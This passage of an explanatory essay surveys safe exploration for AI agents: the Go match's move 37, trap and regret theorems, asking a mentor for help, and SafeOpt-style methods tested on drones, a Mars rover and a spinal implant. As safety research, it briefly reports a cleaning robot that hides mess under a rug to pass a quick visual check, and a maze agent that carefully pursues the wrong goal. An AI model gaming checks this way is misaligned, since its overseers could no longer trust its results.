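# Can an AI agent explore safely beyond its human supervisors' expertise?

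## What it means to act beyond a supervisor's expertise

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and responds to the result. Most methods for keeping an agent safe rely on a supervisor, the person or group responsible for judging and correcting its actions. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can try actions with unknown consequences without doing serious or permanent harm. This is harder in frontier science, new software and long-range strategy, where the supervisor may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one, sometimes even after the agent has taken it.

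### Move 37

The best-known example of an agent surpassing expert judgement is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 placed a stone where professionals did not expect one. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise". Other commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

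Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that the program had two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that predicted the winner. The program learned from expert human games before playing against itself. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to Redmond, the move lay at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and the program promoted it only after working through the variations. A rule against moves that experts almost never play would have excluded it, and a commentator with a veto quite possibly would have rejected it too.

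Move 37 was a good move, but less exceptional than its legend suggests. In an online discussion titled *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, reports that stronger modern programs rate the move as good but rate other moves about equally well, and that their estimate of who is winning hardly changes after it is played. The move still matters for supervision because experts mistook a sound move for a blunder.

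Nobody had to settle the disagreement in advance, because a game of Go soon ends in a clear score. The organisers expected each game to last four to five hours (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*). Players can also clear the board and start again. AlphaGo had done its real experimenting that way, in hundreds of thousands of practice games against itself, where a terrible idea wasted only some computing time. Such practice can be very fast. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the successor program AlphaZero started from random play and, after eight hours of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee.

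In game 4, AlphaGo answered Lee's brilliant move 78 with a genuine mistake at move 79 and lost. Two days later it won game 5 and finished the match 4–1. An agent running a chemical plant might propose a step that every engineer on site takes for a mistake, but the engineers could not safely find out who was right by letting the agent continue, as they could in a game of Go.

### Learning by trial and error

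AlphaGo's self-play is an example of reinforcement learning. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on chess programs, gives the textbook definition, in which an agent learns which action to take in each situation to maximise the sum of a numerical signal, the reward, over time. In chess the reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

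Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to discover them by exploring. To explore is to take an action whose consequences the agent does not yet know, in order to learn from it or find something better. Exploration is dangerous because of traps, which are situations where no later action can recover what was lost. Go has no traps in this sense, because losing one game does not prevent the next. There are many traps outside games, and theorists have proved that an agent exploring without help cannot in general avoid them.

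### The coffee robot's first vase

An agent's experience before deployment helps only as far as it resembles what the agent meets later. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from a single hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

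Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee at a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, the robot finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even welcome, and the training data are consistent with all three.

A little notation shows why. Let C be the value of the coffee made and B the number of vases broken, and suppose that the owner wants the robot to maximise

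C − λB,

where λ measures how much the owner minds losing a vase. In training there was no vase, so B was always 0 and the term λB vanished. The data therefore fit λ = 100 exactly as well as λ = 0, or a negative λ for an owner who has always hated that vase. A million more mornings at an empty counter would leave the tie unbroken, however clever the learning algorithm.

The designer could add vases to the training data, but that would solve the problem only for vases. Plaut argues that no training set can cover everything in a sufficiently general environment, and that situations that did not exist during training will keep arising. On this view, distribution shift is inevitable, and the useful question is what the agent should do when it happens.

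The robot's uncertainty about the vase is epistemic, meaning that more information could remove it. More information about a fair coin, by contrast, would not help anyone predict the next toss. Plaut proposes that the robot ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives.

That works here because the robot needs to learn what the owner wants, and the owner knows. A chemist whose agent proposes an untried catalyst also knows what she wants, a high yield and no explosion, but she may have no idea whether this catalyst will give her that. If she doesn't know, asking her won't answer the question.

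### Expertise that others have, and expertise that nobody has

Sometimes the chemist lacks knowledge that other people have. In an extreme example from *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it hard to see how average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI assistance. The supervisor could pass the question to a string theorist, but that takes time and money. The supervisor would also have to notice that the question needs an expert, and a crowdworker who finds a flawed paper convincing has no reason to refer it to one.

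At other times, no expert knows the answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. A supervisor in 1880 who sent a question about light to the leading physicists would probably have received a confident answer that relied on the aether. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Asking more physicists in 1880 would have helped little, since they shared the error.

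Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that scientists recover from such errors by building on a hypothesis and revising it when it fails. This iteration works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but it also requires that a failed test be survivable.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, criticise rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. An agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained physical problems through animism. They would rather base rewards on measurements from the world, such as the tensile strength of a new material or the exam results of a language student.

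Silver and Sutton's argument is convincing about actions like move 37. It is weaker on traps, because the consequences can be measured only after the agent has acted. They concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. They reply that people can correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error, which is true as long as people can still make corrections after the errors.

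### Two questions to ask of a novel action

How much the supervisor's ignorance matters therefore depends on two properties of the action. The first is whether anybody can easily check the result. According to Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, checking is easy when people agree on what counts as a good solution, a test takes seconds, many tests can run at once, and the test tracks real quality closely. A sudoku solution meets these conditions, whereas a diet of "only bison and broccoli" is quick to propose but takes years to evaluate.

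The other property is whether a mistake can be repaired. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because some irreversible errors can still be adequately repaired. For example, the owner of the coffee robot cannot unbreak a mug but can buy another.

| | A mistake can be undone or repaired | A mistake cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| The result is cheap to check | Mathematics: a new proof in a formal language. Software accepts or rejects it, and a rejected proof costs only computing time. | Code: a new script that reorganises a live database with no backup. Tests expose a fault within minutes, after the records have gone. |
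| The result is costly to check | Laboratory science: a new alloy meant to last for decades. Ageing tests take years, but the laboratory can throw a bad sample away. | Strategy: a new military posture towards a rival state. Years may pass before anyone can tell whether it worked, and there is no second attempt. |

With the formal proof, the supervisor's expertise hardly matters, as long as the statement proved is the one people cared about. No mathematician had to judge the individual attempts of the program AlphaProof, for example. Silver and Sutton describe how it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working against a formal proving system.

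The database script poses a different problem because the check on it, though excellent, comes too late. The laboratory can wait for the alloy's tests, but there is a risk that others will start building on the material before the results are in.

The strategic decision offers neither protection. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of judging whether an advanced AI system is safe to deploy. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system, and people might discover the error only through the damage. In his classification of research, Carlsmith similarly trusts people to evaluate work that they can judge by whether a number improves, or test by experiment or mathematics. He is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it".

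Tasks in the same field can belong in different cells. A backup puts the database script in the same cell as the proof because the script's changes can then be undone, while an experiment with a contagious pathogen may be irreversible. Engineers can often make their actions reversible by using copies, test environments and slow rollouts. Strategists can do so less often because their rivals respond to the first attempt.

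### The problem statements of 2016

Machine learning researchers usually trace the way they now state these problems to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It describes five research problems about accidents and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the five are directly relevant to acting beyond a supervisor's expertise.

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent experiment without letting it do something dangerous. A cleaning robot, for example, should be able to try different mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, so they do nothing to avoid danger. A little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers is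 safer buying a book about them than buying a tiger. Designers can also hard-code a safeguard, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when judging its work carefully takes too long to do every time. An office-cleaning robot's real goal might be for the user to be happy with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot then learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. One remedy the paper proposes is to show the agent its true reward only a small fraction of the time and have it learn which of the quicker signals predict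 that reward.

Both the phrase "safe exploration" and the work on it predate 2016. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, credits it to a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda. In a 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues placed it on a common agenda with four other problems and called it arguably the most studied of the five.

Amodei and colleagues define both safe exploration and scalable oversight in ways that assume a supervisor who would recognise the right answer. In safe exploration, the designer has already specified the correct objective. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the objective or has some way to evaluate it, but evaluation takes too many resources. Neither description covers a supervisor who could study the agent's proposal for a year and still not know whether it was safe.

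The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger draws a further distinction between preventing accidents while an agent explores and controlling what it explores for. Suppose an agent trained on small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit, has learned to seek the arrow rather than the exit. In a larger maze where the two are far apart, it may explore skillfully and without accidents, but it will be looking for the arrow. It has no reason to try both places and learn which one its designers meant. Getting better at this kind of exploration makes the agent more capable without correcting its goal. Most research on safe exploration concerns accidents, and a method that prevented all of them could still produce an agent that carefully pursues the wrong goal.

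Proposals for governing an agent in unfamiliar territory are of three broad types. Conservative extrapolation keeps the agent close to what evidence already supports. The agent may start from actions known to be safe and move outward, plan for the worst plausible case, or be penalised for departing from trusted behaviour. Under deference, the agent hands decisions it is uncertain about to its supervisor, which helps most when the supervisor, or someone the supervisor can reach, knows the answer. Under staged autonomy, the supervisor expands what the agent may do unsupervised one step at a time, granting each step only on evidence from the one before.

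## Why an agent cannot try everything and stay safe

All of these proposals limit what the agent may try, so it may never learn that an action it avoided was a good one. No algorithm, however clever, can in general explore freely, learn from its mistakes and stay out of traps. The proofs of this also show which assumptions would get around the problem.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One traps it in a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other traps it in a state where it receives 0 at every step. The agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which. Marcus Hutter used this example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and researchers now call it the Heaven or Hell problem.

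Theorists measure an agent's losses by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a stated standard. Here the standard is someone who knows the right action. Over T steps, an agent that picks correctly loses nothing and one that picks wrongly loses T. If each action is equally likely to be the right one, the expected regret is

½ × 0 + ½ × T = T/2.

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) points out that no algorithm can do better, even if it knows everything about the problem except which action is which. Choosing at random doesn't help, and neither does more computing power. In most learning problems, theorists hope for regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average loss stays at half a point per step, because the agent learns which action is which only when it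 can no longer use that knowledge.

The argument holds even when the odds are uneven. For any first choice an agent might make, there is an environment where that choice is catastrophic. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore argues that no single agent can perform well in every environment.

If a third action lets the agent stay where it is for a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent can avoid Hell with certainty by never leaving, but it then loses 0.4 per step compared with Heaven, forever. It cannot guarantee both safety and near-optimal reward. A chemist's agent with one reliable catalyst and one untried one is in much the same position.

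### A more forgiving standard

Perhaps it is unfair to judge the agent forever by its first choice, since it had no information to go on. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a more lenient standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

The definition uses the value of a policy, meaning the reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V for the value of the agent's policy given its history so far, and V* for the value of the best policy given that same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

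V* − V → 0 with probability 1.

An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

An agent can fall into a trap and still meet either version of the standard. In Hell, V* and V are both 0, so the gap between them has closed. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) acknowledges that even an agent which destroys itself on its first step meets the standard.

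*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The proof relies on the No Heaven assumption, which says that in the real environment no course of action has a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal rewards forever. The paper is concerned with the agent's own destruction, but the result applies equally to other events, such as a fire that burns down the laboratory.

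The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant can open a certain valve whenever the plant is idle. It has opened the valve three times, with poor results, and will never open it again. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one so far, except that opening the valve a fourth time brings maximal reward forever. The agent's evidence fits both worlds equally well. If a program can simulate the real world, a slightly longer program can simulate the second one, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.

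In the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the plant is idle, because the agent only has to open the valve. But the agent leaves it shut, so it receives exactly what it would in the real world. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of the agent's policy then stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap between V* and V never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore open the valve a fourth time. The same reasoning applies to a fifth time, a sixth, and so on without end, and to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

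Suppose some sequence of actions has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. After N attempts, the agent's chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. The agent can survive in the long run only if such opportunities stop arising.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that second situation "incapacitated", meaning that after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. The word is an interpretation and not part of the proof. They grant that it would be odd to call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer reach any fatal state would have lost much of their ordinary ability, since a person can do fatal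 harm with even a pen.

Jan Leike had already observed in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that such an agent must try every trap it can find, since any of them "might contain hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues also ran three such agents on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. The agents explored until they fell into a trap, which carried a penalty of 30 points per step forever.

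### How small risks multiply

A knowledgeable supervisor does not remove the difficulty either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a supervisor, called a mentor, to choose an action for it. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

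Multiplication treats small risks very differently from addition. Take an agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step, and hence a payoff of 0.999 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

- over 1,000 steps, 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%;
- over 5,000 steps, 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%.

If the payoffs were added instead, the same agent would score 4,995 out of 5,000. But to have a 99% chance of getting through all 5,000 steps, it would need to reduce the risk per step to about two in a million.

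Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of queries to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1. So unless the agent keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate forever, there are environments where the mentor is certain to be safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

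The result holds even when similar situations carry similar risks. Here is a rough version of the construction, with illustrative numbers. An agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1. That range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section a coin toss has decided which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The mentor knows every coin toss, but the agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer about another.

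If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplained. The agent has to guess in those, and it guesses wrong about half the time, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. No single one is very dangerous, and the average risk is 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

### The assumption that every mistake is reversible

Most research on exploration avoids these problems by assuming that there are no traps. Usually it assumes ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally explain this as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

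The assumption lets an agent explore simply by favouring whatever it has tried least. One algorithm, R-MAX, plans as though every action it doesn't yet know well enough came with a bonus equal to the largest reward available. In an ergodic environment, the agent loses some time this way, but it can always come back and use what it has learned. If there is a trap nearby, the bonus leads the agent into it.

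Researchers also had a mathematical reason to adopt ergodicity. Heaven or Hell shows that no algorithm can be guaranteed slowly growing regret without some assumption about how states connect, and ergodicity is a convenient one. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. Cohen and colleagues compare assuming ergodicity to assuming that noise is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Algorithms built for Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm built for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a world with traps because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

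Terminology varies. Osband and Van Roy call an environment with this property "communicating", and reserve "ergodic" for the stronger property that every state is reachable under any policy. In a related usage, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues' *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls a reward process ergodic when the long-run average for one agent equals the average over many agents.

Their example is a delivery robot. The direct route takes it through a crowd and earns 90 points per trip, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns more, about 89 points. But a robot that always goes through the crowd earns less than 9,000 points on average before someone destroys it, however long its owner hoped to use it. A robot on the safe route passes 9,000 points on its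 113th trip.

### How far the proofs reach

No computer could run the kind of agent described in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The theorem also concerns the infinite long run and does not give a time by which the agent must be destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof also relies on the agent being unable to dismiss any computable possibility, however far-fetched. Most agents would give no weight to the idea that opening a valve for the fourth time brings paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it, and he had good reason not to, since people and stones fall when dropped from a height.

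Cohen and colleagues argue for a general setting because the real world is not a small, fully observable system, and a theorem about such systems would leave open the hope that the difficulty fades as AI advances. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a universal guarantee, but a weaker reason to expect a particular agent to behave recklessly, because an agent with sound knowledge can rule out most dangerous experiments without running them. How much it can rule out depends on how closely the new action resembles what people or the agent already understand, and an untried catalyst may resemble it only slightly.

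Plaut and colleagues' result is also about the worst case. It needs a mentor whose correct answers change arbitrarily from one section to the next, and real expertise usually has more of a pattern. They show that when the mentor's policy comes from a class that a standard algorithm could learn if there were no danger, an agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. However, this guarantee is weaker when the mentor is less safe. For applications where nobody is almost always safe, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

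### What each escape has to assume

Every positive result in this area adds something missing from Heaven or Hell. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work by whether it assumes errors are recoverable, gives the agent prior knowledge or allows outside help. The paper's own method combines outside help with smoothness, the assumption that similar situations carry similar risks.

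| Escape | What it adds | The difficulty beyond the supervisor's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Resets or recoverable errors | Someone can return the agent to the start, or it can make up for any error later. | Nobody may know in advance which new actions are reversible. |
| Prior knowledge | The agent starts with a safe policy, or knows which actions are catastrophic. | Nobody can list the dangers of actions that nobody has studied. |
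| Smoothness | Evidence about one situation carries over to similar ones. | A new situation may resemble nothing familiar, or only appear to. |
| A mentor | Someone can name a safe action when asked. | The mentor may not know one. |
| A lower standard | The agent need not match the best possible policy. | The agent may pass up better actions, or a trapped agent may count as a success. |

Lowering the standard can be reasonable. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simplified version that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875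 to the agent, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% confident that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though the second action might still start giving rewards later.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem, Cohen concludes more bluntly: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted entity explore for the agent. This works well if that person already knows where the traps are, but if nobody does, it only changes who takes the risk. For example, a chemist who tests the unknown catalyst herself can cause the same explosion.

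Even with a mentor, an agent needs smoothness, meaning that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that without it, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor follows a fairly simple policy. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped abruptly at 3 mm, however, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and an agent that had seen only smaller spots would have no warning of the jump.

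## Exploring outward from actions known to be safe

An agent that knows a few safe actions can try others that differ only slightly from them. The actions or situations established as safe make up its known-safe set, and each successful test can enlarge that set. This approach assumes smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar consequences, and uses that assumption to limit how far the next step may go.

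### A measured margin and a maximum slope

Suppose a chemist's agent runs a reactor at 80 °C, where the pressure is 12 bar below the vessel's limit. The chemist knows that changing the temperature by one degree never changes the pressure by more than 2 bar. The agent can therefore safely try any temperature up to 86 °C. If the pressure gauge may be wrong by 2 bar, the agent should assume a margin of only 10 bar and raise the temperature by at most 5 degrees.

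The figure of 2 bar per degree is an example of a Lipschitz constant. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for any two actions a and b,

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L × d(a, b),

where d(a, b) is the distance between the actions. Let g be the safety margin, and let l(a) be the lowest margin at a that fits the measurements. Then action b is safe whenever

l(a) − L × d(a, b) ≥ 0.

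The agent now tries 85 °C and measures a margin of 9 bar. After allowing 2 bar for gauge error, it can count on 7 bar, which is enough for another 3.5 degrees, so the known-safe set extends to 88.5 °C. Every action in the sequence is safe by induction, because the agent adds a new action only when the measurement from an action already in the set shows that the new one is safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this rule and proof.

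### How SafeOpt chooses its next test

In practice the agent has several noisy measurements and needs to combine them. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before the first measurement, the agent's designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two actions are correlated. The correlation usually fades with distance, at a rate set by the length-scale. After some measurements, the process gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every action, tested or not. σ is small near tested actions and grows further away.

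The agent turns these numbers into a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ, where a larger β means more caution. If the process estimates a margin of 10 bar at 83 °C with a standard deviation of 1 bar, β = 2 gives bounds of 8 and 12 bar.

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and three co-authors published in 2015, uses such bounds to look for the best action without testing an unsafe one. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety limits separate from performance. If the chemist's agent is searching for the highest yield, each round goes as follows.

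1. The agent updates the known-safe set. It adds every temperature that the distance rule certifies, using the lower bounds on the margin.
2. Within that set, it marks the temperatures that could be the best. If 80 °C is sure to yield at least 60%, a temperature that yields 55% at most is out, but one that might yield anything from 50% to 70% stays in.
3. It also marks the temperatures that could expand the set. A temperature qualifies if a measurement as good as its upper bound would certify at least one new temperature.
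4. It tests whichever marked temperature has the widest bounds, adds the result to the Gaussian process and starts again.

At first the agent mostly tests actions at the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty is usually greatest. Once the set becomes hard to expand, the agent alternates between trying to expand it and comparing the best candidates.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and the agent identifies, after a finite number of tests, an action within ε of the best one it could have reached safely. The designer can make δ and ε as small as desired, but smaller values require more tests. The proof assumes at least one safe action to start from, well-behaved measurement noise, and a known limit on how irregular the safety function is, as measured using the kernel.

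That limit, the Lipschitz constant, is hard to specify. The paper warns that a wrong value can make the algorithm too cautious or lead it to test something unsafe. In their experiments, the researchers drop the constant and treat an action as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound on its safety margin is above zero. The assumption about how fast safety can change, even among untested actions, then rests entirely on the kernel. The researchers fix the kernel before the first test, because tuning it to data the algorithm selected can produce bounds that miss the true function.

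### Drones and a spinal implant

The first test on a real robot used a small four-rotor drone. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a version of SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the drone's position controller. They divided the possible settings into 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre. They started with a stable but sluggish controller and counted a setting as unsafe if it did significantly worse than this controller.

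After 30 tests the drone moved quickly and smoothly, and none of the settings tested had been unsafe. The same kind of search without the safety rule would have started with the setting whose result was most uncertain, and that setting makes the drone unstable.

The experiment used β = 2, a less cautious value than the theorem calls for. If the Gaussian process is right, a setting at the edge of the known-safe set then has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and thirty independent tests there would all be safe only about half the time. The drone's risk was probably lower, because many of its tests were well inside the edge and the researchers had chosen a short length-scale, but 30 safe tests are still weak evidence that 30,000 would all be safe.

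In the 2016 experiments, the researchers tuned a more sophisticated controller and again defined safety by performance, this time by how closely the drone followed its target position. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which scored well by that measure but amplified sensor noise, and the drone crashed badly enough to end the run. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings.

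The researchers could repair the definition because they understood drones and could tolerate losing one. SafeOpt keeps a measured quantity above a threshold, so somebody has to know which quantity to measure. A supervisor who does not understand why a new process might fail may choose the wrong quantity, and might not discover the mistake until the process fails.

In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) propose StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that expands the known-safe set first and then looks for the best action, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two. Separating the stages is convenient when safety and benefit are measured in different units or with different instruments. For example, a doctor could begin by asking a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt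 and found good actions sooner.

Sui and colleagues also used it to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of a patient paralyzed in all four limbs. Over ten weeks and 564 trials of gripping, the algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 rounds, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The study had only one patient, though. The method also assumes that the patient's response stays the same over time, but ten weeks of practice alone might have strengthened the grip.

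### Being able to get back

Unlike a drone that can return to its starting point after each test, an agent moving through a landscape may reach a place that is safe to stand on but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before the agent enters a new state, SafeMDP checks that the state is safe, that the agent can get there, and that a safe route leads back to states already known to be safe.

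The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a height map of a real 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a more cautious limit of 25°. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground and never entered the crater. When the researchers removed the check for a return route, the rover soon got stuck. When they removed the slope limit instead, the rover crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe climb.

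The check works because the rover can predict where each move will take it, even on unfamiliar terrain. An agent that releases a new organism or publishes a new attack technique cannot predict the results in this way, and it may not know whether they can be reversed.

### Starting from a policy instead of a set of actions

Recent work has moved from tuning a few numbers to learning whole behaviours. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is safe but mediocre, which a designer might train in a simulator or on old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try to improve on the cautious policy and hands control to that policy while it can still keep the agent safe.

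The algorithm has a budget for the total cost of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting obstacles. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy then takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may proceed. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over at once. Between runs, the agent practises in a learned model of the world, where an attempt ends as soon as it would trigger the takeover. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can safely get more reward without it. As the model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and the algorithm allows the agent a wider range of actions.

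Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent within its safety limit in every episode with high probability, and that its average shortfall against the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained under slightly wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within the limit every time. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

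The limit applies to expected cost, so an individual run can still exceed it. The theory also assumes that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states the cautious policy would never have entered. That is plausible for a car that can brake, but an agent halfway through an unfamiliar chemical synthesis may have no fallback that safe, because stopping could be as dangerous as continuing.

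Other papers vary the same idea. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a plan to be safe in every sampled model of the world, and they too tested their method on a real robot. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) replaces the distance rule with Gaussian process bounds for problems where outcomes are partly random. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the SafeOpt loop to the settings of a communications network. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits each policy change so that it uses up at most half of the lower bound on any safety margin. The problems have become harder, but the guarantees still depend on a safe start and some form of smoothness.

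### An agent with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has a policy from earlier training but no mentor. At each step, the agent faces a new situation and either commits, by following its policy, or abstains, by doing nothing for a reward of 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining is safe, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

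They describe each situation by n numbers and place the familiar training situation at the origin, so that distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. They assume that

- committing is beneficial at the origin;
- the reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous, with a constant L that the agent knows;
- the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
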